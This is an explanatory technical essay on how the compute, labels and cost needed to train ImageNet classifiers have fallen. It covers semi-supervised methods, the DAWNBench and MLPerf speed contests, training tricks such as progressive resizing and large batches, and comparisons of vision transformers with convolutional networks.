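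Selecting the images also takes compute. Scoring every image with a trained network requires one forward pass through ImageNet, which takes a third of the compute of a training epoch for a network of that size. This adds about 8% to a four-epoch run but only 0.4% to a 90-epoch run. Training the scoring network from scratch would take far more compute. Pruning is therefore less promising for a quick run to AlexNet's accuracy than for long runs, or for a pruned set that many people reuse.

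### Training with fewer labels

Researchers usually test learning from few labels by keeping all of ImageNet's photographs but only 1% or 10% of the labels. One percent is 12,811 labels, or about 13 per category. The network first learns from the photographs alone, which is called self-supervised pretraining, and then uses the labels to learn the categories.

CPC v2, the main method Hénaff and colleagues tested, cuts each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid of overlapping patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then uses the patches on one side of the photograph to predict the numbers for a patch further along, and picks the right one out of a set of decoys. Doing this well requires learning which shapes and textures belong together. After 200 epochs of this training, Hénaff and colleagues added a classifier and trained it on the labelled photographs.

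With 1% of the labels, CPC v2 reached 78.3% top-5 accuracy, just below AlexNet's level. ResNet-200 had reached 44.1% when trained on only those labeled photographs. With half of the labels, CPC v2 reached 81.2% top-1 accuracy, one point more than ResNet-200 reached with all the labels.

These savings in labels required much more computation. The 200 pretraining epochs are more than twice AlexNet's 90, and because the patches overlap, the network processes 3.4 times as many pixels as the photograph contains. The combined network has over 500 million weights, compared with about 60 million for ResNet-200. When Hénaff and colleagues trained this larger network in the ordinary way with all the labels, it did no better than ResNet-200, so the extra size helped only with the pretraining.

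#### The exchange of labels for compute

Chen and colleagues' method, SimCLR v2, makes two randomly distorted versions of each photograph. The network learns to give similar outputs for the two versions and different outputs for other photographs. After 800 epochs of this, the network trains briefly on the labelled images.

With 1% of the labels, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 82.5% top-5 accuracy, more than three points above AlexNet's level. Since it processed two versions of each photograph in every epoch, the pretraining took

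800 × 2 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3 × 3.86 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds.

That is about 90 times as much compute as AlexNet used and about 4,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B0 needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The network used one-hundredth as many labels and 200 times as much compute as the same ResNet-50 in the retraining study, which passed AlexNet's accuracy after eight epochs with all the labels. Matching AlexNet with so few labels probably takes less compute than this, because Chen and colleagues wanted the highest possible accuracy and the network might have passed AlexNet's level well before the end of pretraining.

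A second comparison avoids this problem by using final accuracy. The largest SimCLR v2 network, with 795 million weights, reached 80.5% top-1 accuracy after 90 epochs of ordinary training with all the labels. With a tenth of the labels, it reached 80.9% after 800 epochs of pretraining and 400 of distillation, in which a new copy of the network learned from the first one's predictions. Counting both versions of each photograph used in pretraining, the training with fewer labels processed more than 22 times as many images as the ordinary training.

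Larger networks also need fewer labels. With 1% of the labels, top-1 accuracy before distillation rose from 57.9% for ResNet-50 to 74.9% for the largest network. In ordinary training on all the labels, the same increase in size added only about four points. Chen and colleagues found this surprising, because one would expect a larger network to memorise the few labelled examples more easily. They conjecture that it learns more general features from the unlabelled photographs, and that some of these features turn out to be useful for telling the categories apart.

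One of their experiments shows how much the unlabelled photographs contribute. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with 1% of the labels, in some cases with help from a larger network that had already been through pretraining:

| What the ResNet-50 learned from | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The labels of 1% of the photographs | 12.3% |
| The same, plus the larger network's predictions for those photographs | 23.6% |
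| The same, plus the larger network's predictions for all photographs | 69.0% |

Each row uses the same number of true labels. Adding predictions for 100 times as many photographs gained 45 points, so a method that needs few labels may still need a great many distinct images.

#### Later results

Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues obtained higher accuracy with vision transformers in *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* (2022). Their method, Semi-ViT, starts with a network that has learned to reconstruct photographs with most of the patches missing. It trains the network on the labelled images and then on all the images. A second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first's, predicts the missing labels, and the method ignores predictions made with low confidence.

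*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) lists 1,600 epochs of pretraining for the base and large versions of these transformers. Each epoch takes less computation than usual because the main part of the network skips the missing patches, which make up three quarters of the image.

| Method | Network | Top-1 with 1% of labels | Top-1 with 10% of labels | Epochs without true labels |
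|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 56.4% | 0 |
| CPC v2 | ResNet-161 with added classifier | 52.7% | 73.1% | 200 |
| SimCLR v2, before distillation | ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 68.4% | 800 |
| SimCLR v2, after distillation | largest ResNet | 76.6% | 80.9% | 1,200 |
| Semi-ViT | ViT-Large | 77.3% | 83.3% | about 1,700 |

(The last column counts two versions of a photograph as one epoch, and for Semi-ViT it includes the final 100 epochs, which mix labelled and unlabelled images.)

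A still larger Semi-ViT reached 80.0% with 1% of the labels and 84.3% with 10%, compared with 86.9% for the same network with all of them. More recent work has focused on getting good results with less additional training. In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) trained already pretrained networks for a few more epochs to group similar photographs together. For one large transformer, this raised accuracy with 1% of the labels from 72.8% to 77.4%. The best MIM-Refiner results were 78.7% with 1% and 83.5% with 10%, slightly below Semi-ViT's. The 1% test was still in use in late 2026, when *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) applied it to another method of self-supervised pretraining.

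Alkin and colleagues also tried using one labelled photograph per category, or 1,000 in all. Their best network reached 64.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 57% for a standard AlexNet trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. However, their best network's pretraining had used all of ImageNet's photographs.

Captions can replace category labels. *Unlabeled Data vs. Pre-trained Knowledge* (2025) reports 66.7% accuracy for a version of CLIP that was trained on captioned photographs and used no ImageNet labels. Adapting such networks with 2% of the labels raised accuracy to as much as 74.0%, while FixMatch, an older method that starts without pretraining, reached 71.5% with 10%. The comparison doesn't count the captioned photographs or compute used for pretraining, so it shows a reduction in data and compute only for someone who can download the trained network.

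## Competitions to train on ImageNet faster and more cheaply

From 2017, several contests ranked computer systems by how quickly or cheaply they could train a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet. In Stanford University's contest, DAWNBench, the best time fell from ten days in October 2017 to under three minutes in May 2019, a more than 5,000-fold speedup in 19 months. This far exceeds the 44-fold saving in operations over seven years because contest times also depend on the software and the type and number of chips. How much a record shows about better methods depends on which of these the rules fix.

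| Contest | Fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Dataset, accuracy | Network, training method, software, hardware |
| MLPerf, closed division | Dataset, accuracy, network, most of the training method | Software, type and number of chips, batch size, parts of the learning-rate schedule |
| AlgoPerf | Dataset, accuracy, network, hardware | Training algorithm |

### DAWNBench's times and costs

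DAWNBench required a top-5 accuracy of 93% on ImageNet's validation images, about the level of a standard ResNet-50. Entrants could use any network, training method and number of machines, and reported the accuracy after every epoch. The contest ranked entries by training time and, for rented machines, by rental cost. Its first round ended in April 2018, but according to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, the organisers kept accepting entries until 27 March 2020.

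These are some of the main entries in the contest's results list, Stanford DAWN's *imagenet training*:

| Date | Team and network | Hardware | Time | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford, ResNet-152 | 4 M60 graphics cards | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | Stanford, ResNet-152 | 8 K80s | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| January 2018 | DIUx, ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 |
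| April 2018 | fast.ai, ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72.40 |
| April 2018 | Google, ResNet-50 | Half a TPUv2 Pod | 30 minutes 43 seconds | – |
| September 2018 | Google, ResNet-50 | 1 Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx, ResNet-50 | 128 V100s | 18 minutes 6 seconds | $118.07 |
| May 2019 | Huawei, ResNet-50 | 128 V100s | 2 minutes 43 seconds | – |
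| March 2020 | Alibaba, ResNet-50 | 128 V100s | 2 minutes 38 seconds | $14.42 |
| March 2020 | Alibaba, ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | 21 minutes 38 seconds | $7.43 |

(DIUx was a technology office of the US Defense Department, fast.ai is a research and teaching group, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

The April 2018 record is 30 minutes 43 seconds on the list, but is often given as under 30 minutes because that figure excludes the time spent saving copies of the network during training. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* gives 24 minutes without these saves.

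The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in eleven months. Hernandez and Brown date this fall to September 2017, but the first entries came a month later, and the $12.60 run dates from September 2018. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point, because Stanford's two runs of October 2017 used the same kind of network but one cost twice as much as the other. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the state of AI, starts from the cheaper run and reports a 150-fold fall to $7.43. It attributes the fall to better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, but newer chips and the switch from ResNet-152 to the much smaller ResNet-50 must also account for a good part of it.

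A listed cost is the running time multiplied by an hourly price, which isn't always the price the team paid. Fast.ai's April run is listed at $72.40, or $24.48 an hour. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, which Jeremy Howard (2018) wrote for fast.ai, put the run's total cost at about a third of the listed figure. The hourly price can also change between entries. Google's first Cloud TPU run, in March 2018, cost $82.07 at about $6.60 an hour, while its September run cost $12.60 at about $4.60 an hour. The total cost fell by a factor of 6.5, of which a factor of 4.5 came from the shorter running time and 1.4 from the lower hourly price.

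Using more machines didn't guarantee a faster run. *Fast.ai Trains Neural Net in Record Time with Super Convergence* (insideHPC, 2018) reports that fast.ai's single machine with eight graphics cards beat an Intel entry that took 3 hours 26 minutes on 128 machines. Intel's machines had ordinary processors, which do far fewer operations in parallel than graphics cards.

### Growing the images during training

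Progressive resizing starts training on small images, which need less arithmetic, and finishes on large ones, which show the detail needed for high accuracy. A convolutional network can train on both because its filters slide over a grid of any size. ResNet also averages the final grid into one number per channel before classifying the image, so its last layer doesn't depend on the image's size.

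In *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe the 28-epoch schedule behind Alibaba's record. They also ran it on 128 V100s and measured how many images were processed per second at each image size.

| Image width | Epochs | Operations per image, relative to 224 pixels | Images per second, one V100 | Images per second, 128 V100s |
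|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 pixels | 13 | 0.18 | 4,400 | 366,208 |
| 128 pixels | 11 | 0.33 | 3,010 | 269,696 |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 1 | 1,240 | 131,712 |
| 288 pixels | 1 | 1.65 | 710 | 72,960 |

The operations per image grow with the square of the width, so the whole schedule costs as much as

13 × (96/224)² + 11 × (128/224)² + 3 + (288/224)² ≈ 10.6

epochs at the usual 224 pixels. A standard 90-epoch run takes 8.5 times as much arithmetic.

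This is a larger reduction than EfficientNet-B1's sevenfold one at about the same accuracy. Alibaba's variant of ResNet-50 takes slightly more arithmetic per image, but not enough to change this. A better training schedule therefore made it possible to train a network from 2015 with no more operations than one from 2019. The rate of progress is also similar, since an 8.5-fold reduction between December 2015 and March 2020 is a halving about every 17 months. No entry in DAWNBench's list applied such a schedule to an EfficientNet, so the contest doesn't show how far the two reductions would combine.

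The running time fell less than the amount of arithmetic. At the speeds Shi and colleagues measured on 128 chips, the 28 epochs would take about 145 seconds, close to the 151 seconds of their actual run. Ninety epochs at full image size would take 875 seconds, six times as long. Small images leave more of each chip idle, so going from 224 pixels to 96 cuts the arithmetic per image 5.4-fold but lets one V100 process only 3.5 times as many images per second.

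### Large batches

The usual way to train on many chips at once is to give each chip a copy of the network and a share of the batch. Each chip calculates how its images would change the weights, the chips average their results, and every copy makes the same update. For most of Alibaba's schedule, each of 128 chips handles 256 images, which makes a batch of 32,768. Each epoch, or pass through ImageNet, then contains only 39 updates, compared with about 5,000 at the traditional batch size of 256. The full 28 epochs contain roughly 1,100 updates, whereas a standard 90-epoch run contains 450,000.

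With so few updates, each one has to change the weights more. A common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, but at the start of training such a high rate can make the network fail to learn. Entrants therefore started with a warm-up. For the largest batches they also used LARS, a method that sets a separate rate for each layer:

layer's rate ∝ overall rate × size of weights ÷ (size of gradient + ε × size of weights)

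The gradient measures how much the error rises or falls as each weight increases, and ε is a small constant. If a layer has small weights and a large gradient, LARS reduces that layer's learning rate, so no layer's weights change by a large proportion in one update.

Even with these measures, large batches usually need more epochs. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs to reach 74.9% top-1 accuracy with batches of about 4,000 images, but more than 80 with batches of about 16,000, which is 30% more computation. A team can therefore set a speed record while training less efficiently by Hernandez and Brown's measure, as long as extra chips more than make up for the extra operations.

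Exchanging gradients between machines takes time too. In Shi and colleagues' initial test with standard software, 128 V100s trained ResNet-50 only 40 times as fast as one. They reduced the traffic by sending only the gradient's largest values between machines. In a 90-epoch test, this lowered the final top-5 accuracy from 93.31% to 93.12%, losing most of the margin above the 93% target. For their 151-second run in August 2020, which came too late for DAWNBench, they used this method only in the first 13 epochs and then sent the full gradient.

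The bill usually rises as chips are added. Three fast.ai entries from September 2018 used 32, 64 and 128 V100s:

| V100s | Time | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29 minutes 43 seconds | $48.48 |
| 64 | 18 minutes 53 seconds | $61.63 |
| 128 | 18 minutes 6 seconds | $118.07 |

Going from 64 to 128 chips saved 47 seconds and nearly doubled the cost, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the software versions differed slightly. Lambda, a computer vendor, ran the 18-minute recipe on a single server with eight newer chips, and training took 2.36 hours (*Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server*). The 18-minute run was about eight times as fast and used sixteen times as many chips.

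### Smaller numbers

Researchers traditionally trained networks with 32-bit numbers, but newer chips handle 16-bit numbers much faster. A V100 can do 15.7 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and, in special units called Tensor Cores, 125 trillion at 16 bits.

Switching to 16 bits alone can ruin a training run, because many gradient values are so small that they round to zero. Loss scaling fixes this by multiplying the error by a large constant before the backward pass, which lifts the small values into the range of 16-bit numbers. The computer then divides the gradients by the same constant before it updates the weights. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) notes that 8-bit numbers generally still stopped networks from reaching full accuracy.

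### Checks on the records

Coleman and colleagues, who ran DAWNBench, repeated the leading entries to see whether the listed times were typical. They ran most entries five times and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Entry | Variation in time | Runs that reached 93% |
|---|---|---|
| fast.ai, 8 V100s | 5.3% | 80% |
| fast.ai, 32 V100s | 11.2% | 60% |
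| fast.ai, 64 V100s | 9.2% | 100% |
| fast.ai, 128 V100s | 12.2% | 100% |
| Google, ResNet-50 on one TPU | 4.5% | 100% |
| Google, AmoebaNet-D on one TPU | 2.3% | 100% |

(AmoebaNet-D is a network that Google found by automated search.)

Variation of this size hardly matters when records fall by a factor of two, but it is larger than the 47-second gap between fast.ai's runs on 64 and 128 chips. The missed targets are a bigger concern. All the entries that missed used progressive resizing, and most of the accepted results in the list are between 93.0% and 93.2%, at or barely above the 93% target. On 32 V100s, two of five runs fell short, though five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Someone who needed 93% accuracy would sometimes have to train the network again, which would raise the average cost above the listed one.

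Teams might also have tuned their settings so closely to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that their networks would do worse on other photographs. To test this, Coleman and colleagues gathered 2,864 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, covering 886 of the 1,000 categories. They took only images posted from 2014 onwards, to avoid overlap with ImageNet, and a person checked each label. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had a top-5 accuracy of 92.2% on the new images. Google's ResNet-50 reached 92.6%, fast.ai's entries were between 91.3% and 91.9%, and AmoebaNet-D reached 91.3%.

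The contest networks therefore generalise almost as well as the ordinary one. The fast.ai entries all score slightly lower, possibly because of their training method. But the test used fewer than 3,000 images, which gives each figure a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Coleman and colleagues also found that even the record-holders left much of their hardware's capacity unused, with some running at a tenth of what their chips could do. In fast.ai's ResNet-50, about 85% of the running time went to operations that didn't use the Tensor Cores. Memory speed limits batch normalization and the step that sets negative values to zero, as it does depthwise layers. Exchanging gradients took about 18% of each epoch on one eight-chip machine and 53% across several machines. The organisers concluded in 2018 that there was plenty of room for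 further speedups, and Huawei and Alibaba soon set records nearly seven times faster than fast.ai's 18 minutes with the same number of V100s.

### MLPerf and the fixed ResNet-50

DAWNBench let entrants choose their own training methods, which made it a poor way to compare chips, since a faster time might come from a better schedule. MLPerf, which a group of companies and universities launched in 2018, addresses this with two divisions. The open division allows any network and method. The closed division, meant for comparing systems, requires a network mathematically identical to a reference ResNet-50, with the same starting weights, optimiser and image processing. Entrants can change the batch size and some details of the learning-rate schedule, because different numbers of chips need different settings. After seeing the results, a team may also adopt a rival's settings and resubmit, so that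 a lucky choice of learning rate doesn't decide the ranking.

The first round, v0.5, set a target of 74.9% top-1 accuracy, and the second raised it to 75.9%. These targets are close to the network's final accuracy, partly because runs vary much more in accuracy during the first 30 epochs than they do later. Most of Hernandez and Brown's epoch counts come from this noisier stage.

For image tasks, each MLPerf result comes from five runs. The organisers discard the fastest and slowest and average the other three. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, published by MLCommons, which now runs the contest, they also adjust the time of any run that reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference program does with the same settings, scaling it to the expected number of epochs. This removes much of the effect an algorithmic improvement would have on the recorded time, so closed-division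 records mostly measure hardware, software and scale.

Timing starts when the system first accesses the data. The measured time excludes up to 20 minutes of preparing the network to run, since that would be a negligible part of a long industrial training run. For ImageNet, the excluded period eventually became far longer than the timed one.

#### Times and numbers of chips

The AI Index reports that the best training time for the fixed ResNet-50 fell eightfold, from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020. The 2018 record used 640 V100s. According to Coleman and colleagues' data, that run took 82 epochs of 4.6 seconds each, or 6.3 minutes in total, and the chips spent 65% of each epoch exchanging gradients.

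| Hardware in the first round | Batch size | Epochs | Speed in images per second | Speed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 V100s | 4,000 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 640 V100s | 16,000 | 82 | 28.2 | 21.6 |

(The last two columns are relative to the smaller system.)

Training took about two and a quarter hours on eight chips. The record run used 80 times as many chips and was 21.6 times faster, so it used 3.7 times as many chip-hours.

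The best results of 2019 and 2020 came from Google's TPUs, and the number of chips in the leading systems rose dramatically, according to the AI Index. The fastest time in each round is therefore a poor measure of progress at a given scale. Mattson and colleagues controlled for scale by comparing the fastest 16-chip systems from the first two rounds, which were six months apart and used the same generation of hardware. Across five tasks, including ImageNet, speed rose 1.3-fold on average, even though some accuracy targets had gone up. Over the same period, the number of chips used for the fastest overall results grew by as much as 5.5-fold. Part of the 1.3-fold gain came from rule changes, such as permission to use LARS, and much of the rest came from better software.

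NVIDIA reported somewhat larger gains for its own systems. In the second round, a single server with 16 V100s trained ResNet-50 in 53 minutes. Across tasks, NVIDIA's time per epoch fell by a factor of up to 5.1 in seven months, with software contributing a factor of up to 1.75.

#### The end of the ImageNet task

MLPerf last included ResNet-50 in round v4.0, in June 2024. (A later version of the results page, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, gives the last round as v4.1. The version from November 2024, when v4.1 was the newest round, lists several other tasks under v4.1 but the ImageNet task only under v4.0, so the later entry is probably a mistake.)

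MLPerf has also dropped its other image-recognition tasks. Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects in photographs, last appeared in v3.1, and a task on medical scans ended with v4.0. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* shows that RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects, was still part of v5.1 in late 2025.

Round v6.0 of MLPerf, in June 2026, has no image-recognition task. The only task related to vision is FLUX.1, a network that generates images. NVIDIA's table of results for that round lists six other tasks, five of which train language models and one a recommendation system. The two newest tasks train language models that use only a fraction of their weights for each word, and MLCommons (2026) describes them as a response to the main trend in the industry. The official series of ImageNet times therefore ends in 2024, and nobody can use MLPerf to find out how much faster the newest chips train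 a ResNet-50.

### Contests over the training algorithm

AlgoPerf, a benchmark designed by Dahl and colleagues, fixes the network and hardware and ranks training algorithms by how quickly they reach the target. Its tasks include training a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. Because entrants can't win by renting more chips or choosing a smaller network, a faster time is much better evidence of an improved algorithm than a DAWNBench or closed-division MLPerf record. However, AlgoPerf excludes the gains from network design that account for much of the progress since AlexNet.

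### Speed runs on a single machine

Records set on one machine avoid most of the overhead of exchanging gradients, so they reflect efficiency better. DAWNBench's second image task, training to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, shows how much the ranking depends on this overhead. A good system can reach that accuracy in seconds.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Chip-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 1 V100 | 58 seconds | 58 |
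| October 2019 | 4 V100s | 28 seconds | 112 |
| December 2019 | 8 V100s | 10 seconds | 80 |
| January 2020 | 4 V100s | 11 seconds | 44 |

The December run holds the record, but the January run took one second longer with half as many chips. Even the 58-second run used less hardware than the December run.

Much of this speed came from a small nine-layer ResNet that David Page designed in 2018. Lambda's *ResNet9* reports that the network reached 94% accuracy in 79 seconds on one V100, less than half the time of fast.ai's winning entry, which used eight V100s. Lambda calls this a more than 16-fold improvement in the efficiency of operations, but the figure measures the reduction in total GPU time, and the number of operations may not have fallen by as much.

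Alibaba's $7.43 run was the fastest single-machine ImageNet entry in DAWNBench, taking 21 minutes 38 seconds on eight V100s. The ffcv programs of Leclerc and colleagues later made similar methods available to users with a single GPU and also loaded images faster. Their shortest ResNet-18 run isn't directly comparable with the DAWNBench entries because its final accuracy is six points below the benchmark's target.

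### Separating the causes of one record

Most DAWNBench entries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one is faster than another. But Alibaba's two runs from March 2020 can be compared with DIUx's run from January 2018, because all three trained a ResNet-50 on V100s. The smaller Alibaba run used eight V100s, the same number as DIUx's.

On eight chips, the time fell from 14 hours 38 minutes to 21 minutes 38 seconds, a factor of 40.6. Better chips can't explain this, although the two cloud companies' machines may have differed in memory and other parts. Using 128 chips instead of eight cut the time by a further factor of 8.2, to 158 seconds. An eight-chip machine cost $24.48 an hour in the first run and $20.61 in the last, a factor of 1.2.

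The 40.6-fold gain comes from doing fewer operations and executing them faster. If DIUx trained for the standard 90 epochs at 224 pixels, and both Alibaba runs used the 28-epoch schedule, the change in schedule accounts for a factor of 8.5. The remaining factor of 4.8 would come from 16-bit numbers and better software.

| Source of the gain | Time, on 128 chips | Cost, on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs and smaller images | 8.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
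| Number format and software | 4.8-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Sixteen times as many chips | 8.2-fold | – |
| Lower hourly price | – | 1.2-fold |
| Total | 333-fold | 48-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the training schedule contributes 37% of the fall in time, extra chips 36%, and number format and software 27%. For the fall in cost, the schedule contributes 55%, number format and software 40%, and the lower price 4%. The split between the first two rows is the least certain, because DAWNBench's list doesn't include the number of epochs DIUx used. If DIUx had already shortened its training to 60 epochs, the schedule's factor would be 5.6 and the factor for number format and software would be 7.2.

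## Comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks

The networks behind the 44-fold estimate are all convolutional. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), adapted from language models, and reported that it matched ResNets with a quarter to half the compute. But convolutional networks need less compute when ImageNet is the only training data, and after pretraining on billions of images, the best networks of each kind are about equally efficient. Transformers use graphics cards more efficiently, which offsets much of their extra arithmetic.

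### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network converts each patch into a list of D numbers, called a token, and adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers for that place in the grid. An extra token collects the information used for the final classification. The common sizes are ViT-S (D = 384), ViT-B (768), ViT-L (1,024) and ViT-H (1,280), and a suffix such as /16 gives the patch width.

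Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, in which tokens exchange information. The computer calculates three lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ sum over all tokens m of exp(qᵢ · kₘ ÷ √d)

Here d is the length of the query. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The output for a patch that shows a dog's ear can therefore depend mainly on the patches that show the rest of its head, wherever they are. After attention, two fully connected layers process each token separately. The first expands it from D numbers to 4D, and the second reduces it back to D.

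For N tokens, one layer costs

multiply-adds = 12 × N × D² + 2 × N² × D

The second term covers comparing the tokens with each other and computing the weighted sums, and it grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling the width and height of the image gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons.

This term is still small at the usual image sizes. In ViT-B it accounts for 4% of a layer's arithmetic at 224 pixels and 11% at 384. Going from 224 to 384 pixels multiplies the number of patches by 2.9 and the total multiply-adds by 3.2, from 17.5 billion to 55.5 billion. Approximations of attention that need less arithmetic can therefore save little computation on ImageNet. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025), which compares a ViT with one such approximation under matched settings, similarly cautions that lower theoretical complexity doesn't always shorten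 the running time for images.

A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer assumes much less about images. Its attention connects all patches from the first layer, and its position embeddings initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches had similar embeddings after training, so the network had learned the layout of the grid from the images, which requires data.

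### The first comparison with ResNets

Dosovitskiy's team pretrained their networks on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images, and then fine-tuned them briefly on ImageNet. ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% top-1 accuracy after 680 TPU-core-days of pretraining. BiT-L, a very large ResNet, had reached 87.5% on the same data after 9,900 TPU-core-days. The two runs also differed in their schedules, optimisers and other settings, so the 15-fold difference in compute doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge.

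They therefore ran a controlled comparison of seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does. All of them trained on JFT-300M for 7 or 14 epochs. These pairs had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | ResNet of similar accuracy | Top-1 accuracy | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Ratio |
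|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 55 | ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 96 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 1,567 | ResNet-200, triple width | 87.2% | 3,306 | 2.1 |
| Hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 | 84.9% | 106 | ResNet-152, double width | 85.0% | 563 | 5.3 |

The published two- to fourfold reduction in compute is an average over five datasets, and on ImageNet the reduction is closer to twofold. The hybrid reduced compute more than either plain transformer, but this advantage disappeared in the largest networks.

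Even a fourfold saving would be slower progress than the earlier estimates suggest. ResNet dates from December 2015, so a two- to fourfold gain by October 2020 means the compute needed halved every 29 to 58 months. The baseline included newer normalization layers, but it wasn't the best convolutional network available in 2020.

The transformer did badly when ImageNet was its only training data. ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% after 300 epochs and fine-tuning at 384 pixels, and the larger ViT-L/16 reached only 76.5%. EfficientNet-B0 had reached 77.1% a year earlier with about 1/140 of the operations per image that ViT-B/16 uses at 384 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M. ViT-B/32 runs slightly faster than ResNet-50. It was much less accurate than ResNet-50 after training on 9 million images but more accurate after 90 million.

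### Better recipes for transformers on ImageNet

Much of the deficit on ImageNet came from the training recipe. Two months after the first ViT results, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) introduced DeiT in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They trained the same ViT-B design on ImageNet alone, again for 300 epochs, and raised its accuracy at 384 pixels from 77.9% to 83.1%. At 224 pixels, DeiT reached 81.8%.

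DeiT relied on heavily distorting and blending its training images. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% without mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. It fell to 74.5% when stochastic gradient descent replaced AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Two other variants failed to train, possibly because the remaining settings didn't suit them.

Touvron and colleagues also trained RegNetY, a family of convolutional networks, with a similar recipe. This makes for a closer comparison than most:

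| Network | Type | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy | Images per second, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | transformer | 4.6 billion | 79.8% | 940 |
| RegNetY-4GF | convolutional | 4.0 billion | 80.0% | 1,157 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 17.6 billion | 81.8% | 292 |
| RegNetY-8GF | convolutional | 8.0 billion | 81.7% | 592 |
| RegNetY-16GF | convolutional | 16.0 billion | 82.9% | 335 |

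The convolutional network RegNetY-8GF matched the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-B with less than half the arithmetic and ran twice as fast. But the larger RegNetY-16GF took 20% longer to train than DeiT-B.

Distillation from a trained teacher network raised DeiT-B's accuracy to 83.4% in 300 epochs and 84.2% in 1,000. The best teachers were convolutional. A RegNetY with 81.7% accuracy raised the student to 82.7%, while a transformer with 81.8% raised it only to 81.9%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably picks up some of the convolutional network's built-in assumptions. The distilled result therefore isn't evidence that a transformer learns efficiently by itself. Running the RegNetY-16GF teacher on every training image also adds about 30% to the compute, not counting the compute needed to train the teacher.

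Later recipes needed neither a teacher nor such elaborate distortions. Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, made a few small changes to the original setup, including smaller batches, fixed position embeddings and light use of RandAugment and mixup. ViT-S/16, at 4.6 billion multiply-adds per image, improved greatly:

| Recipe | 90 epochs | 150 epochs | 300 epochs |
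|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Original with RandAugment and mixup | 71.6% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| All changes | 76.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

The new training recipe gave higher accuracy after 90 epochs than the original did after 300. The network's arithmetic hardly changed, so the recipe alone reduced the compute needed to match the original's accuracy by a factor of at least three. The saving cannot be calculated at 76.5% accuracy because the original recipe levels off at about 67%.

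In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) raised the accuracy of the larger transformers by training for longer and using three simple image alterations. ViT-B reached 82.8% in 300 epochs, 83.1% in 400 and 83.7% in 800. They also saved compute without losing accuracy by training on smaller images, then for 20 epochs at full size. ViT-H reached 85.1% when trained mostly at 154 pixels, compared with 84.8% at 224.

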